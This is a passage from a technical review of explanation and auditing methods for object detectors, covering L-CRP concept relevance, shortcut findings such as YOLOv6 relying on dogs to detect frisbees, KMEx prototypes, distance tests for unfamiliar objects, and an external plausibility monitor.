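An ordinary heat map is even less useful for a detector than for a classifier, because it often just resembles the predicted box. If the detector finds a horse, the heat map may show an auditor only that it used the horse's pixels. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues therefore divide the explanation among the detector's internal channels. A channel is one entry of the latent vector, taken at every position in the feature map. They treat each channel as a concept, which someone can interpret by looking at the images in which it mattered most.

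Their method, L-CRP, needs no change to the detector. It starts from the class score of one box and passes this score backwards through the network as "relevance". Each unit distributes its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes 4.5 back to the first source and 1.5 to the second. Adding up the relevance at all positions of a channel shows how much that channel mattered for the box. L-CRP then traces relevance backwards from this channel alone to produce a heat map of where the evidence for that one concept was.

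Dreyer and colleagues then calculate a context score, the share of a channel's positive relevance that lies outside the object's box. If 8 units of relevance lie inside and 2 outside, the score is 0.2. An auditor can sort channels by this score and look at the highest first, without knowing in advance what to look for. The score misses background inside the box, such as the road between a pedestrian's legs.

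To check the scores, the researchers replaced the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. Channels with a high context score should change most. The table compares L-CRP with Grad-CAM and with plain activation maps, which show only where a channel responds. The correlation covers two detectors and two segmentation networks together, while the typical error is for the detector YOLOv6:

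| Map used for the context score | Correlation with measured change | Typical error for YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|
| L-CRP | 69% | 17% |
| Activation | 65% | 41% |
| Grad-CAM | 25% | 23% |

A channel can respond strongly to something in the image that doesn't influence the detection in question, such as a second giraffe next to the first, so activation maps exaggerate how much the detector uses context. ProtoP-OD's prototype maps have the same weakness, because they show where a prototype matches but not whether the transformer used that match for a given box. An auditor could apply a method like L-CRP to ProtoP-OD too.

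The most useful finding comes from L-CRP, which showed that YOLOv6 used dog features outside the bounding box when it detected a frisbee. In an example image, the detector missed the frisbee once the dog was edited out. Switching off the dog channels inside the network lowered the frisbee score before the final sigmoid by about 6% in images with a dog, and had no significant effect in images without one. A 6% drop is usually harmless, since it would reduce a score of 3.0 to 2.82 and the confidence from 0.95 to 0.94. It matters mainly for frisbees that the detector barely recognises.

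The researchers found a similar dependence between people and surfboards. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Switching off person channels affected surfboard detections more than switching off surfboard channels affected person detections, and in some images switching off just three background channels made the detector miss the board. This is close to a complete audit of a shortcut, from the first suspicion to a confirmed cause and a likely explanation in the training data, and it needed no built-in structure.

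Studying channels takes more work than studying CSPP's prototypes. To cover 80% of the relevance with one version of the method, an auditor would have to study about 18% of the channels in an average YOLOv6 layer, or 41% in YOLOv5. In a 512-channel layer, 18% is 93 channels, while CSPP has at most four prototypes. But CSPP's prototypes are too general for a shortcut to show up as a separate one.

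### Prototypes fitted to a trained model

Fitted prototypes can reduce this workload by grouping similar decisions. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) does this for trained image classifiers. Its method describes each decision with a profile that lists how relevant each concept was to the prediction, then groups the profiles within each class. The centre of each group is a prototype for one way of reaching that class.

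Suppose the method were applied to frisbee detections, and most profiles had 80% of the relevance on "disc" and 5% on "dog", while a smaller group had 45% on "disc" and 40% on "dog". An auditor would see the smaller group as a separate prototype and could look at its images together. A new detection far from both groups would also deserve attention, because the detector reached it in an unusual way. These prototypes describe what the model used, whereas CSPP's describe what its latent vectors look like.

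Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, go further and turn a trained classifier into a prototype model. Their method, KMEx, has two steps:

1. It collects the latent vectors of each class's training images and divides them into groups by k-means clustering. K-means assigns every vector to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The final centres are the prototypes.
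2. It replaces the final layer with a simple rule, which gives an image the class of the nearest prototype.

The backbone stays the same. Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx on seven datasets with a ResNet-34 and compared it with models that learn prototypes during training. They call a prototype a ghost if it is never the nearest one to any training image. Four of the datasets show the pattern:

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-34 | After KMEx | ProtoPNet | Ghosts in ProtoPNet |
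|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 17% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 22% |
| CelebA (faces, male or female) | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 70% |

The first three columns of figures give accuracy. KMEx had no ghosts on any dataset, which is almost guaranteed because k-means places its centres among existing vectors. ProtoPNet's ghosts are more troubling, because an auditor would spend time on prototypes that don't represent any group of images. This ProtoPNet had prototypes for whole images instead of patches, so the percentages may not apply to the usual version.

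The experiment strengthens the objection from neural collapse, where the proposal was also to average latent vectors after training. With KMEx, a few averages per class are enough to preserve accuracy on these datasets. But KMEx produces a new model, so anyone auditing the original should check where the two disagree. Two classifiers that are each about 85% accurate could in theory disagree on 29% of images, if they never made a mistake on the same one. The real figure is probably far lower because these two share a backbone.

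The evaluation doesn't include planted shortcuts, but one example suggests how an auditor might find a shortcut. For a bird photograph from STL-10, the map for the nearest prototype highlighted the head, beak and eyes, along with part of the sky. That would give an auditor reason to test the class on birds without sky behind them.

Concept vectors can also be fitted to named object parts in detectors. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) studied three unmodified detectors of different designs, all trained on COCO. They used the features of one detector, YOLOv5, to extract image patches that looked like legs, heads and torsos. They pasted these patches onto random noise and fitted concept vectors to the layers of all three detectors, which represented similar concepts at similar relative depths. CPD's part vectors therefore have counterparts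 in ordinary detectors, and fitting them required 100 patches per part instead of labels on every training image. The study used only people whose boxes covered at least 20,000 pixels. A pedestrian 50 pixels high covers about 1,000, so the method might not work for people far from the car.

### Distance as a test for unfamiliar objects

Prototypes seem well suited to finding unfamiliar objects, because a detector can measure how far a new object's vector lies from every class prototype. An auditor chooses a distance limit for each class, for example the distance that includes 95% of correctly labelled objects in a validation set. The detector flags any detection that lies beyond the limit for every class.

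As an example, take a latent space with only two dimensions, in which the prototype for "car" is at (0, 0) and the one for "pedestrian" at (4, 0). Suppose that 95% of cars lie within 1.5 of their prototype and 95% of pedestrians within 1.2 of theirs:

| Object | Latent vector | Distance to "car" | Distance to "pedestrian" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | (1.0, 0.6) | 1.17 | 3.06 | accept as car |
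| Horse-drawn cart | (1.8, 1.6) | 2.41 | 2.72 | flag |
| Shop-window dummy | (3.5, 0.6) | 3.55 | 0.78 | accept as pedestrian |

An ordinary classifier that has to choose the nearer class would label the cart a car. The limits prevent this, but they don't help with the dummy, because the backbone has placed it among the pedestrians.

Most flags would also be false alarms if unfamiliar objects were rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 detections show unfamiliar objects, and that the test catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 80 of the 575 flagged detections, or 14%, would then show unfamiliar objects. That many false alarms may be acceptable when an auditor is collecting images for later review, but not when a car would brake for each one.

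Researchers have trained some detectors specifically to recognise unknown objects using the shape of the latent space. In 2022, Han and colleagues introduced OpenDet, which pulls the vectors of each known class together so that unknown objects are more likely to land in the sparse regions between classes. SIREN, introduced by Du and colleagues the same year, places the vectors on a sphere and draws each class towards its own direction.

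Such shaping should help, because if the vectors of known cars are widely scattered, the 95% limit has to be wide and more unknown objects fall inside it. The class prototypical loss of Perez and colleagues reduced this scatter relative to the distance between classes. But the training data contain no unknown objects, so the loss doesn't determine where their vectors go. A backbone that learns to place all pedestrians near one point may place dummies there too. Good separation of known classes therefore doesn't show that a detector will recognise unknown objects, and the test has to include objects absent from the training data.

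The built-in prototypes of some detectors add little to a test for unfamiliar objects. In CSPP with one prototype and a positive weight, limiting the distance to the prototype has the same effect as raising the confidence threshold. For a separate check, an auditor needs a measure that the confidence doesn't already express, such as Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much pedestrian vectors usually vary in each direction. Auditors can also compute this distance for an ordinary CSP.

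With PIEDet, a long vector can score high even if it lies far from the prototype, so distance can provide information that the score doesn't. An auditor could flag detections with a high score and a large distance.

All of these tests start from a box, so they can't flag a cart that the detector missed altogether.

### An external check of each box

A second model can also help catch mistaken detections. The concept-based monitor in *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* raises an alarm if its class for a box differs from the detector's. It looks for five parts of a person and five parts of a car, including wheels, windows and licence plates. A filter removes much of the influence of colour and lighting. A moderate change in brightness reduced the monitor's accuracy on people from 89% to 34% without the filter, but only from 87% to 86% with it.

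The monitor had mixed success on real detectors. Its developers first tested it on hallucinated objects, which are boxes that don't overlap any labelled object of the same class. With YOLOv5 on COCO, it found about 120 of roughly 3,000 hallucinated people (4%) and raised about 480 false alarms. It found 12% of hallucinated cars.

These figures probably understate the monitor's performance. The developers inspected more than 50 of the hallucinations it had supposedly missed, and most were errors in the dataset, such as real people left unlabelled, so the monitor was right not to raise an alarm.

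It did much better after training on examples of a particular detector's mistakes. The next test counted misplaced boxes as errors too, and used SqueezeDet, a small detector, on the driving dataset KITTI:

| Objects | Training on SqueezeDet's mistakes | Correct alarms | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | No | 83% | 1% |
| Pedestrians | Yes | 72% | 95% |
| Cars | No | 96% | 7% |
| Cars | Yes | 81% | 56% |

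After this training, the monitor is no longer independent of the detector, and a new version of the detector might require new examples. The developers tested only people and cars, and didn't measure how the monitor handles unfamiliar objects. They point out that finding a detector's mistakes is a different task from finding unfamiliar inputs, because detectors also make mistakes on familiar objects.

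The monitor's main advantage for an auditor is that it works with any detector. To be worth building into a detector for this task, prototypes should find errors that such a monitor misses.

### An experiment that would compare the two approaches

None of these studies tests whether an auditor finds more errors in a detector with built-in structure than in the same detector without it. Sun and colleagues compare two different classifiers without human auditors, and Gautam and colleagues compare built-in prototypes with fitted ones but don't look for errors. CSP and CSPP would suit a direct test if both were trained with the same settings and to similar accuracy.

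The developers would plant a shortcut in rendered street scenes, for example a yellow sign placed next to half of the pedestrians and nowhere else. In control versions, the sign would appear just as often without a pedestrian, so it would not help the detector find pedestrians. Removing the sign from test images would show which detectors had learned to rely on it.

Auditors who know nothing about the sign would work in three groups:

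| Detector | Tools |
|---|---|
| CSPP | Its own prototypes, as well as L-CRP and fitted prototypes |
| CSPP | L-CRP and fitted prototypes only |
| CSP | L-CRP and fitted prototypes |

Comparing the two CSPP groups would show whether CSPP's own prototypes help when good tools are already available. Comparing CSP with the CSPP group that has the same tools would show whether the training losses make the latent space easier to examine. For each group, the researchers would record the shortcuts found, the shortcuts wrongly reported in control versions, and the hours spent.

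The experiment would have to be fairly large. If one group finds 60% of the shortcuts and another finds 80%, the difference is only 1.4 times its standard error with 20 shortcuts per group, which is too small to reliably distinguish from chance. With 100 per group, it is 3.2 times. Planting several different shortcuts in each detector would save training time, although results from the same detector wouldn't be fully independent.

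The developers could also use the same detectors to test how well each method flags unfamiliar objects. They would leave wheelchair users out of the training data, set each method's limit so that it flags 5% of ordinary pedestrians, and count how many wheelchair users each method flags. They would have to count separately the wheelchair users the detector draws no box around, because no distance limit can flag them.
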